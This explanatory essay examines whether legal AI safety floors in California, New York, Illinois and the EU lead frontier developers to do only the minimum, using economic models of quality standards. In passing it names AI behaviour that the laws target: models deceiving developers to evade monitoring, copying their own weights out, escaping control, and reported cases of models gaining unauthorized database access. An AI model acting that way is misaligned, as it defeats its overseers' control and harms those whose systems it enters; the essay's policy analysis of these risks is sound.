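# Do mandatory AI safety minimums become de facto maximums?

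## The safety minimums that now apply to AI companies

A mandatory minimum, or floor, is a level of safety effort or performance that the law requires and that companies are free to exceed. Governments have set such minimums for cars, medicines and food for generations. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted them for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own. Some people who want safer AI fear that a company that would otherwise have done more may do only what the law requires, so that the minimum becomes a maximum in practice. The minimum could also have no effect on such a company, or lead it to do even more. Which outcome is likely depends a good deal on what the laws contain.

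The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among them. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, so the laws treat their theft as a safety problem. A deployer is a company that puts such a model to use in a product or decision, often after adapting it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a primer from a Washington think tank, lists software development, cybersecurity, scientific research and public services among the uses. (In the state statutes "deploy" has another meaning: a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others.)

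A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. A typical framework names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, describes the tests for them, and commits the company to extra protections once a model has them. Developers wrote these documents before any law required them. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. The law therefore required roughly what the leading companies were already doing, and a bigger change from companies that published little.

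### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and became the model for the other states. Much of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), is identical to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is similar but adds a yearly outside audit, which no state had required before, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well.

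The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties, and a Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, compares the Code with SB 53.

| Law | Scope | Main duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
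| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As in California, but with the framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours; file an ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit of compliance; file an ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
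| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and offered in the EU | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate severe risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

The 10²⁶ figure counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. The EU threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, though the European AI Office can grant a company a waiver.

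All three states target "catastrophic risk", which they all define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. These definitions exclude everyday harms, such as bias in a hiring tool.

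In the report that accompanies each new model, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to give little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

Incident reports cover harm that has already happened. They also cover one kind of warning sign, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. How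 much companies report depends on how the duty is worded. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. The institute suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language.

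The state fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large developers (the Illinois provision is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*). A frontier developer below the revenue line must therefore file reports but does not face these fines if it fails to. The EU can impose much larger fines. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3 percent is $600 million.

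All of these duties fall on developers. Deployers' duties will come mainly from the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

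### Duties to act and required levels of safety

A law can require a restaurant to write down how it stores meat, post the document on the wall and follow it. Writing and posting the document are duties to act. The law can also set a required level of safety, such as keeping the refrigerator below 5°C.

Almost all the requirements in the state laws are duties to act. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protective measures, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks from the company's own internal use of its models. But the developer picks the thresholds and the measures, and no provision sets a limit on acceptable risk. The developer must comply with the framework it has written, so it may well become bound to a level of safety, but it chooses that level and can change it if it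 publishes the new version of the framework with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also leaves a gap between the minimum and good practice, because developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports on new models. Illinois copied that sentence, but New York left it out. New York's act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which is stricter wording for the same kind of duty.

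The Illinois auditor must determine whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and reports, and how good its internal controls are. A company with a modest framework that it carries out faithfully should therefore pass. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and gets to see unredacted documents. New York and Illinois will also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains little beyond names, addresses, owners and contacts.

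*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says lawmakers face a dilemma, because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late leaves the public exposed. In response, California deliberately let the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. That evidence is supposed to inform later and better rules.

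New York at first passed a bill that set a required level of safety. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the standard applied to the model itself, so a court could have found even a well-documented model too dangerous to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, preferred the New York bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because the bill would give members of the public recourse against companies that fail to protect them.

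Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the ban with duties modeled on California's and cut the maximum fines by 90%. They also let the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, including additional reporting requirements, but the act doesn't instruct it to decide how safe a model must be.

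The EU comes closer to setting a required level. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks and to keep cybersecurity "adequate", and the Code of Practice partly specifies the security duty. As Kodama and Chen explain, a signatory must at a minimum defend its models against outside attackers who do not work for a state and against insiders, which include any model that copies its own weights out of the company. The fixed list omits foreign intelligence services, but a signatory must also plan for other attackers it has reason to expect. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except where a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with the model before release. These provisions set levels of effort, but signatories judge whether a model's overall risk is acceptable by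 criteria they define themselves, much as in California.

Stopping at the minimum means something different under each kind of rule. Outsiders can compare a company with the minimum when the law sets a specific level. But if the law only requires a company to write and publish a framework, stopping at the minimum means having a thin framework, and thinness is hard to measure.

Two proposals would move the states toward required levels of safety. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would order regulators to adopt minimum standards for the content of frameworks by July 1, 2028, and to review the standards every year. The standards would be meant to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards on November 18,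 2026, along with mandatory third-party oversight, an emergency power to shut AI down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His plan is not yet law.

### What remains voluntary

The Code of Practice is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so by other means.

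The main federal instrument in the United States is a set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under a December 3 timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

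If the companies keep to those dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But unlike the state laws, these "minimum standards" are voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no fine under the accord.

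## What it means for a minimum to become a maximum

Overcompliance is safety effort beyond the legal minimum, such as hiring outside auditors before any law requires them. Extra safety can prevent lawsuits, attract customers and satisfy employees who care about it, but it costs money and delays products. In the simplest economic model, a company keeps adding safety as long as it expects the benefit of a little more to outweigh the expense and delay. The level at which it stops is s*, and the legal minimum is m.

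If the company's preferred safety level, s*, is below the legal minimum, m, the minimum is binding. The company has to rise to m and has no reason to go further, since m is already more than it wanted. If s* is above m, the minimum is slack. It rules out only levels the company had already rejected, so the company stays at s*. Either way, it chooses the larger of the two, max(s*, m).

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing deployers. The developer invests either the legal minimum or the amount that maximizes its own profit, whichever is higher. This rule fails for very high minimums, which could drive a company out of the market. If the law instead sets a minimum for the deployers' finished products that is no higher than the level they would reach anyway, nobody's investment changes. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement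 and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model is a benchmark and not a forecast for the state laws.

On this benchmark, a minimum below a company's current level doesn't by itself make the company lower that level. The law must also move s*, by changing either the company's own reasons or what customers and other companies do. Let s₀ be the level the company would choose without the law, and s₁ the level it would prefer once the law has changed its circumstances. The company then ends up at max(s₁, m). People who fear that minimums become maximums believe that s₁ is well below s₀, but it could also equal or exceed s₀.

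### De facto maximums and legal ceilings

People use the word "ceiling" for two different things. A de facto maximum is a legal minimum that companies are free to exceed but in practice don't. A legal ceiling is a rule that forbids stricter requirements. For example, if a building code requires framing with 2×6 lumber, an architect can still specify 2×8s, as STRUCTURE magazine points out. If every architect in town specified 2×6s anyway, the code would be a de facto maximum. A state law that barred the town from requiring 2×8s would be a legal ceiling, though architects could still choose them.

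In the United States, legal ceilings usually come from preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. But some preemption sets only a floor. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal ones but lets states adopt stricter ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, the Supreme Court has held that state law can interfere with federal goals when Congress meant to establish a "regulatory ceiling".

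The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create such a ceiling for AI. It would prohibit states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The bill would restrict only the states, so a developer could still publish more than the federal law required or hire a second auditor.

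A legal ceiling can still help produce a de facto maximum. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, points out that a federal floor leaves room for stricter state rules and for the common law, which courts develop case by case, while a ceiling shuts out both. A ceiling that blocked negligence suits would therefore remove one reason for companies to exceed the minimum. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so such suits would probably survive it. Supporters of ceilings value the certainty of a single rule, but Buzbee replies that giving one institution all the decisions can freeze regulation, which would leave an outdated minimum in place. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, has the same worry about a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

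Critics sometimes conflate the two problems. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns of an industry-written federal standard that would override state laws and legitimize business as usual. Congress could preserve the state laws by deleting the preemption clause, but companies might still treat the federal standard as good enough.

### Five possible outcomes

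Suppose that three developers differ in how many people they employ on safety. Without a law, A employs 100, B employs 60 and C employs 20. A new law then requires each to have at least 50 people working on a list of tasks, such as testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Of A's staff, 60 already do these tasks, as do 50 of B's and all of C's. (The real frontier laws require nothing so easy to count, and headcount is a crude measure of safety, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

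| Case | A | B | C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This year, no law | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| No effect on A and B | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Compression from above | 75 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Bunching at the minimum | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Diversion | 100, with 30 moved to listed tasks | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Next year, no law | 150 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Next year, stagnation | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 |

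C must hire 30 people in every outcome, so the outcomes differ only in what A and B do. If the law doesn't affect them, the average rises to 70. In compression from above, A and B cut staff but stay above the minimum. A loses a quarter of its safety staff, but the average stays at 60 because C's new hires offset the cuts. In bunching, the outcome that literally fits the term "de facto maximum", A and B both fall to the minimum of 50.

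Stagnation takes time to appear. Suppose that by next year AI models have become so capable that the same protection takes 50% more people. All three developers would have hired enough people to keep pace without the law, but under it they keep the staffing they had once C complied. Nobody has cut a job, but A's 100 people now provide only the protection that 67 provided a year earlier. Risks from real models have grown since California passed SB 53, so a developer whose safety work has not grown since then now provides less protection. Singer and colleagues note that dangers that were hypothetical before the law have since been documented, including models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

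Diversion changes what people work on but not how many there are. Suppose 30 of A's 40 people on unlisted tasks, such as studying how models manipulate users, move to listed ones. A now looks better by the law's measure, but its protection against manipulation gets worse. The move could still be an improvement if the list covers the most serious dangers and A had been neglecting them, but it does harm if A's original priorities were better than the legislature's.

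A could also grow beyond 100 because of the law, so a complete test has to look for increases as well.

### The argument in four steps

The fear rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some companies would exceed the minimum without the law.
2. The law weakens their reasons for doing so.
3. Nothing of equal force replaces those reasons.
4. So those companies fall toward the minimum.

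Examples of companies and professionals exceeding minimums are easy to find. AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks are one. Mitchell (2025), in *Breaking the code*, a guide from the American Institute of Architects, tells architects they have a responsibility to exceed the building code when their professional judgment calls for it. But a company that exceeds the minimum today might have stopped doing so anyway. New York Assembly member Alex Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, argues that AI companies have failed to meet voluntary commitments and have undercut each other on safety to release products sooner. If Bores is right, s₀ was already falling, which leaves less overcompliance for the law to eliminate.

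A law could weaken a company's reasons for overcompliance in at least six ways. One is through liability. Extra safety is valuable partly because it protects a company in court, but it loses that value if courts or legislatures treat meeting the minimum as sufficient care. Another is by reducing the market's reward for safety. Customers can rarely judge a model's safety for themselves, so they may stop paying more for a careful developer's model once every developer can call itself compliant.

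The safety of an AI product depends on both the developer and the deployer, so a deployer may also do less if the law makes the developer do more. Economic models disagree about the overall effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) finds that a weak minimum can reduce total safety, while in Tsoy's model deployers cut back but total safety doesn't fall.

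The remaining mechanisms involve the company's own staff and documents. People who did safety work because they thought it was right may come to see it as a legal chore, which weakens their motive. Compliance reports also take time that staff could spend looking for new dangers. Finally, a law can penalize a company for breaking its own promises. SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, so an ambitious framework carries more legal risk than a modest one. A developer that responds by promising less may still do just as much, so a shorter framework is weak evidence that safety has fallen.

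Even if all these routes are real, the conclusion could still be false, because a law can also create reasons to do more. One is competition, as Bores argues. If A spends two months on testing while C skips it, A loses customers to C. Once the law makes C test as well, testing loses A fewer customers, and s₁ may rise above s₀. A might also want a margin above the minimum in case an auditor disagrees with its count, or because it expects the minimum to go up. Whether A does less than before depends on whether the law removes stronger reasons for caution than it adds.

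Even when the balance is negative, a company may not fall all the way to the minimum. Suppose the law removes the reasons behind 20 safety jobs at each company and adds none. A drops from 100 to 80. B would drop from 60 to 40, but the legal minimum is 50, so it stops there. The minimum has become a de facto maximum for B but not for A, which would reach it only if the law removed the reasons behind 50 jobs. So companies slightly above the minimum are the most likely to end up exactly on it.

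### The comparison with a world without the law

A law is to blame for a company's low effort only if the company would have done more at the same date without it. The company's effort before the law passed can be a bad guide to what it would have done, and so can the gap between its current effort and the minimum.

Every company in an industry may sit exactly at the minimum, which looks like bunching, because the legislature required all of them to do what the best one was already doing. If A employed 100 people and the law set the minimum at 100, B and C would rise to it and overcompliance would disappear, though A did nothing different. The FRONTIER Act would go some way in this direction, since it would require large developers' frameworks to incorporate widely accepted best practices. Such a minimum becomes a de facto maximum only if A would later have gone beyond 100 and the law keeps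 it from doing so. The law could have that effect if A expects each improvement to become a duty it can never drop. But the same expectation could also encourage A to improve, because the duty would fall on its rivals too and may cost them more.

Commercial pressure can also reduce safety effort after a law takes effect. Suppose investors lose interest in AI, and A cuts its safety staff from 100 to 70 in the year after the law takes effect. If A would have cut to 70 anyway, the law had no effect on it. If A would have stopped at 80, the law accounts for 10 of the 30 lost jobs. Now suppose A cuts to 50 instead, but would have cut to 30 without the law. In that case, the law saved 20 jobs. A company exactly at the minimum may therefore have cut its effort because of the law, or the law may have kept it from cutting further.

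Researchers can't observe what regulated companies would have done without the law, so they look for similar companies that the law doesn't cover. A difference-in-differences study compares how the two groups change over time. If an outcome fell from 100 to 70 at regulated companies and from 100 to 75 at similar unregulated ones, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 5. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The method suits an industry with thousands of firms in different states, such as nursing homes under staffing minimums. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and California's law covers most of the large ones, which leaves hardly any for comparison.

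The leader's score and the average can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the law causes A to drop from 100 to 85, B stays at 60, and C rises from 20 to 50. The average rises from 60 to 65. Someone who worries about leaders losing ambition would say the law did harm, and someone who worries about careless companies would say it did good. They agree on the facts but want the law to achieve different things.

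The choice between them depends on where the danger lies. Suppose each company's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 divided by the number of its safety staff, so that the first people it hires reduce the risk most. C's chance then falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, while A's rises from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. Expected harm falls unless an accident at A would do more than 17 times as much damage as one at C. If the law had brought A and B all the way down to 50, average staffing would have fallen to 50, but expected harm would still fall if accidents at all three were equally bad. It would rise if an accident at A were about three times as damaging as one at B or C. That ratio is quite possible, because the most careful developer may also have the most capable model.

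This arithmetic leaves out what others learn from the leader. C can copy a test that A invents, and a legislature that bases its minimum on industry practice can later require that test of everyone. If A stops inventing tests, the average may look fine for some years, but the legislature will later set a lower minimum than it otherwise would have.

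## What economic models predict for firms above the minimum

The rule that a company chooses the larger of m and s* treats s*, the level of safety the company prefers, as fixed. But s* depends partly on the company's rivals and business partners, and the law may change what they do. Economists studied this problem long before frontier AI, using models of product quality in general, which includes safety. In these models, a minimum forces the maker of the worst product to improve it, and the maker of the best product, which already complies, has to decide how to respond.

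### Why the leader may go higher

In the classic model, two firms sell versions of the same product. Each picks a quality level and then a price. A better product costs more to develop, but each copy costs no more to make. All buyers prefer higher quality, but some will pay more for it than others. A buyer who values quality at t per unit, and pays price p for a product of quality s, gains t × s − p. If the two products were equally good, everyone would buy the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until they earned almost nothing. To avoid this, one firm sells a good product at a high price, and the other sells a poor product at a low price.

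*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) adds a minimum quality standard to this market, set so that only the better product already meets it. The weaker firm has to improve, which makes the two products more alike, so the firms compete harder on price. The leader then raises its own quality, even though it already complied, to restore some of the difference in quality. It can't restore all of it, so prices fall relative to quality. More people buy, and every buyer ends up with a better product.

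Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, calculated that when a slightly higher minimum adds one unit to the weaker product's quality, the leader adds 0.14 units. The leader's product starts out about five times as good, so if the weaker product improves by 10 percent, the leader's improves by only about 0.3 percent. The leader also loses profit, because it spends more on quality and faces a stronger rival.

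Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell find the same pattern in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* for firms that attract customers by exceeding a standard, for example with environmentally friendly products. Both firms improve their products, and prices and the industry's total profit fall.

Ronnen's result could depend on the kind of cost, the kind of competition or the number of firms, and later economists varied each of these. In Crampes and Hollander's *Duopoly and quality standards* (1995), higher quality makes each copy more expensive to produce, and every consumer buys one of the two products. According to the summary in Garella's *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (2003), a mild minimum still raises both qualities and total welfare under this kind of cost, but it lowers the leader's profit.

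*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti 2000) keeps Ronnen's development costs but has firms compete over quantity. Each firm commits to an amount of output, and prices adjust until all of it sells. This competition is less intense than competition over price, so the higher-quality firm has less need to restore its lead when a minimum raises its rival's quality. Pezzino calculates that it adds only 0.04 units of quality for each unit the weaker firm adds. Both firms still raise quality, but Valletti found that even a mild minimum reduces total welfare, because the firms lose more profit than consumers gain. People sometimes cite this welfare result against minimums.

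That verdict excludes effects on people who neither buy nor sell the product. Each unit added to the minimum lowers the firms' profit by about 0.136 and benefits consumers by about 0.103, in the model's units. The verdict would therefore reverse if each added unit also benefited outsiders by more than 0.033. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) adds that a minimum can make it harder for firms to collude, and that this gain may outweigh the loss.

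### When the leader cuts back

The leader does reduce quality in a model by Scarpa (1998), which has a third firm between the best and the worst and returns to price competition. Pezzino explains why. When the minimum lifts the worst product, the middle firm improves its own to get away from it, even though this brings it closer to the leader. The leader then faces a stronger rival and lower prices. This gives it a reason to invest more, to get away from the middle firm, but the best product also earns less, so investing in it brings a smaller return. The lower earnings matter more, and the leader cuts its quality slightly.

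Pezzino then modeled three firms competing on quantity, and the leader no longer cut its quality. The table shows how each firm responds when the minimum raises the worst product's quality by one unit.

| Market | Middle firm | Leader | Average quality of products sold | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two firms, price competition | none | +0.14 | +0.43 | rises |
| Two firms, quantity competition | none | +0.04 | +0.31 | falls |
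| Three firms, price competition | +0.23 | −0.06 | −0.12 | falls |
| Three firms, quantity competition | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.15 | falls |

With three firms and price competition, average quality falls, mainly because the leader loses some customers and people who used to buy nothing start buying the cheaper products. Pezzino calls this effect "perverse" and attributes it to the leader's cut in quality. But if each firm kept its share of sales, the average would rise by about 0.16, since the other two products improve by more than the leader's gets worse. A regulator of smoke alarms would probably welcome the new buyers, since a mediocre alarm is better than none.

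A 10 percent improvement in the worst product lowers the leader's own quality by only about 0.02 percent, because the leader's product starts out more than 26 times as good. Pezzino's figures also suggest that the leader's quality hardly changes in any of these modeled markets because it depends almost entirely on what the leader's own customers will pay. The leader chooses a quality of about 0.126 in all four markets, and a firm with no rivals would choose 0.125.

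These figures apply to small increases in the minimum. A larger increase could push the weakest firm out of the market. Pezzino cites a result by Lutz (2000) for a market with two firms. If the minimum is so high that the weaker firm barely breaks even, the leader can profit by lowering its quality slightly, because the tougher competition drives the weaker firm out.

A minimum can also lead the leader to lower its quality when there are only two firms. In Garella's model, buyers care about brand and design as well as quality, and every consumer buys from one firm or the other. The return on extra quality is proportional to a firm's share of customers. When a minimum forces the rival to improve its product, the leader loses customers and so earns less from extra quality. Suppose brand preferences have a strength of 1 and the weaker firm pays twice as much as the leader for the same improvement.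 Without a minimum, the leader chooses a quality of 0.356 and its rival 0.156. The leader's best response to a rival of quality q is (3 − q)/8, so if a minimum raises the rival to 0.25, the leader drops to 0.344.

Ronnen's and Garella's models differ on why a firm needs quality. In Ronnen's model, only a difference in quality protects the leader from a price war, so the leader tries to preserve it. In Garella's, loyal customers already protect the leader, and it uses quality mainly to win more of them. Even then, the leader lowers its quality by only about 3 percent and stays well above the minimum.

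### A weak minimum for deployers

In these models, the firms sell competing products. AI developers and deployers work on the same product one after the other, and this gives a minimum another way to do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models one developer and one deployer. They first agree on how to share revenue. The developer then brings the model to a safety level g, and the deployer raises it to a final level d. Revenue is r × d, so customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of it. The payoffs are:

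- Developer: δ × r × d − c₀ × g²
- Deployer: (1 − δ) × r × d − c₁ × (d − g)²

The cost coefficients c₀ and c₁ multiply squared terms, so each additional unit of safety costs a company more than the last. Either company can refuse to take part, and then both get zero.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, the developer receives d/2 − g² and the deployer receives d/2 − (d − g)². The deployer moves last. Its marginal revenue from safety is 1/2 and its marginal cost is 2(d − g), so it adds 0.25 whatever level the developer chose. The developer can predict this. Its own marginal revenue is also 1/2 and its marginal cost is 2g, so it invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

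Now suppose the law sets a minimum for the deployer's finished product but none for the developer. The developer can keep investing 0.25, or invest nothing and let the deployer do all the work the law requires.

| Minimum for the deployer | Developer's payoff if it invests 0.25 | Developer's payoff if it invests nothing | Final safety | Deployer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
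| 0.30 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 | 0.1875 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.0049 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing. If the developer invested nothing, the deployer would stop at 0.30, and the developer would get half of that, 0.15, which is less than the 0.1875 it gets by investing. With a minimum of 0.40, the developer gets 0.40/2 = 0.20 without investing, so it stops investing. The deployer then has to supply all 0.40 itself and keeps only 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than walking away. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

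This is literally a de facto maximum. Although the minimum appears non-binding, it guarantees the developer a certain level of safety at the deployer's expense, so the developer no longer has to invest to get it.

The minimum does damage only when it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the guarantee is worth too little to the developer. Above 0.50, the minimum exceeds what the companies would have done without it, so final safety rises, but the developer still invests very little. At a minimum of 0.60, it invests about 0.05, just enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing.

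Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for any split in which both companies get part of the revenue. The range is narrower when the developer's share is smaller, and at 20 percent it runs only from 0.45 to 0.50. They also simulated a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. When the law regulated only the deployer, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer.

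A minimum for the developer can prevent this. When the deployer's minimum is 0.40, a developer minimum of 0.12 is enough. Stopping at 0.12 would give the developer 0.20 − 0.0144 = 0.1856, slightly less than it gets by investing 0.25. It therefore goes back to investing 0.25, more than twice its own minimum, and final safety returns to 0.50.

### Regulation as a commitment device

Higher minimums for both companies can make both richer. Suppose the law requires safety of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. The developer invests 0.5 and the deployer adds another 0.5. Each company then earns 1/2 − 0.25 = 0.25, up from 0.1875, and final safety rises from 0.5 to 1.

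The companies could try to agree on these levels without a law, but the agreement would collapse. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the deployer would do best to add only 0.25. The deployer would then get 0.75/2 − 0.0625 = 0.3125, and the developer would get 0.75/2 − 0.25 = 0.125, less than it would get without an agreement. A developer that expects this won't invest 0.5. The law works as a commitment device, meaning it makes a promise credible by removing the option to break it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

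Both companies end up exactly at their minimums, though the law has held neither of them back.

In the simulations, a regulated developer exceeds the required safety level if work on safety makes performance cheaper to improve. If safety and performance compete for resources, investment in both generally falls, and the companies may specialize, with one working on safety and the other on performance.

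### Why Tsoy finds no such damage

In Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing deployers, minimums never reduce safety investment. The developer invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer decides how much safety to add and then how much to sell. Accidents cost the deployers money through lost reputation or penalties, so they will pay more for a safer model.

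Each deployer has a target for total safety and adds whatever the developer's work leaves missing. Suppose the target is 50 units and the developer supplies 30, so each deployer adds 20. The different minimums then work as follows:

- A minimum of 40 for finished products changes nothing, because they already reach 50.
- A minimum of 60 for finished products forces total safety up. The developer supplies at least as much as before, since each unit it supplies saves every deployer some expense, and it collects part of the savings in fees.
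- A minimum of 45 for the developer makes each deployer cut its own addition from 20 to 5. Total safety stays at 50.
- A minimum of 55 for the developer makes the deployers stop adding anything, but total safety rises to 55.

A very strict minimum can still drive the developer out of the market, because the higher costs may lead deployers to stop using the model.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which assumes quadratic costs and leaves out both competition among deployers and a detailed bargaining process. The bargaining process may well be the most important of these differences. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares in advance, so a developer that invests nothing still collects half the revenue. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee after the deployer has seen what it is getting, so a developer that invests less receives a lower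 fee.

A variation on the worked example supports this. Costs are still quadratic and there is still one deployer, but the deployer now keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee. The two companies negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and it equals half of the deployer's gain. Without a law, the developer still invests 0.25, the deployer adds 0.50, and final safety is 0.75. Suppose the law then sets a minimum of 0.70 for the deployer. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer gains only 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21, and the developer's fee is 0.105. If the developer invests 0.25, it receives a fee of 0.25 at a cost of 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. It therefore keeps investing, and final safety stays at 0.75. A different fee arrangement is enough to remove the problem, even with quadratic costs and no competition among deployers.

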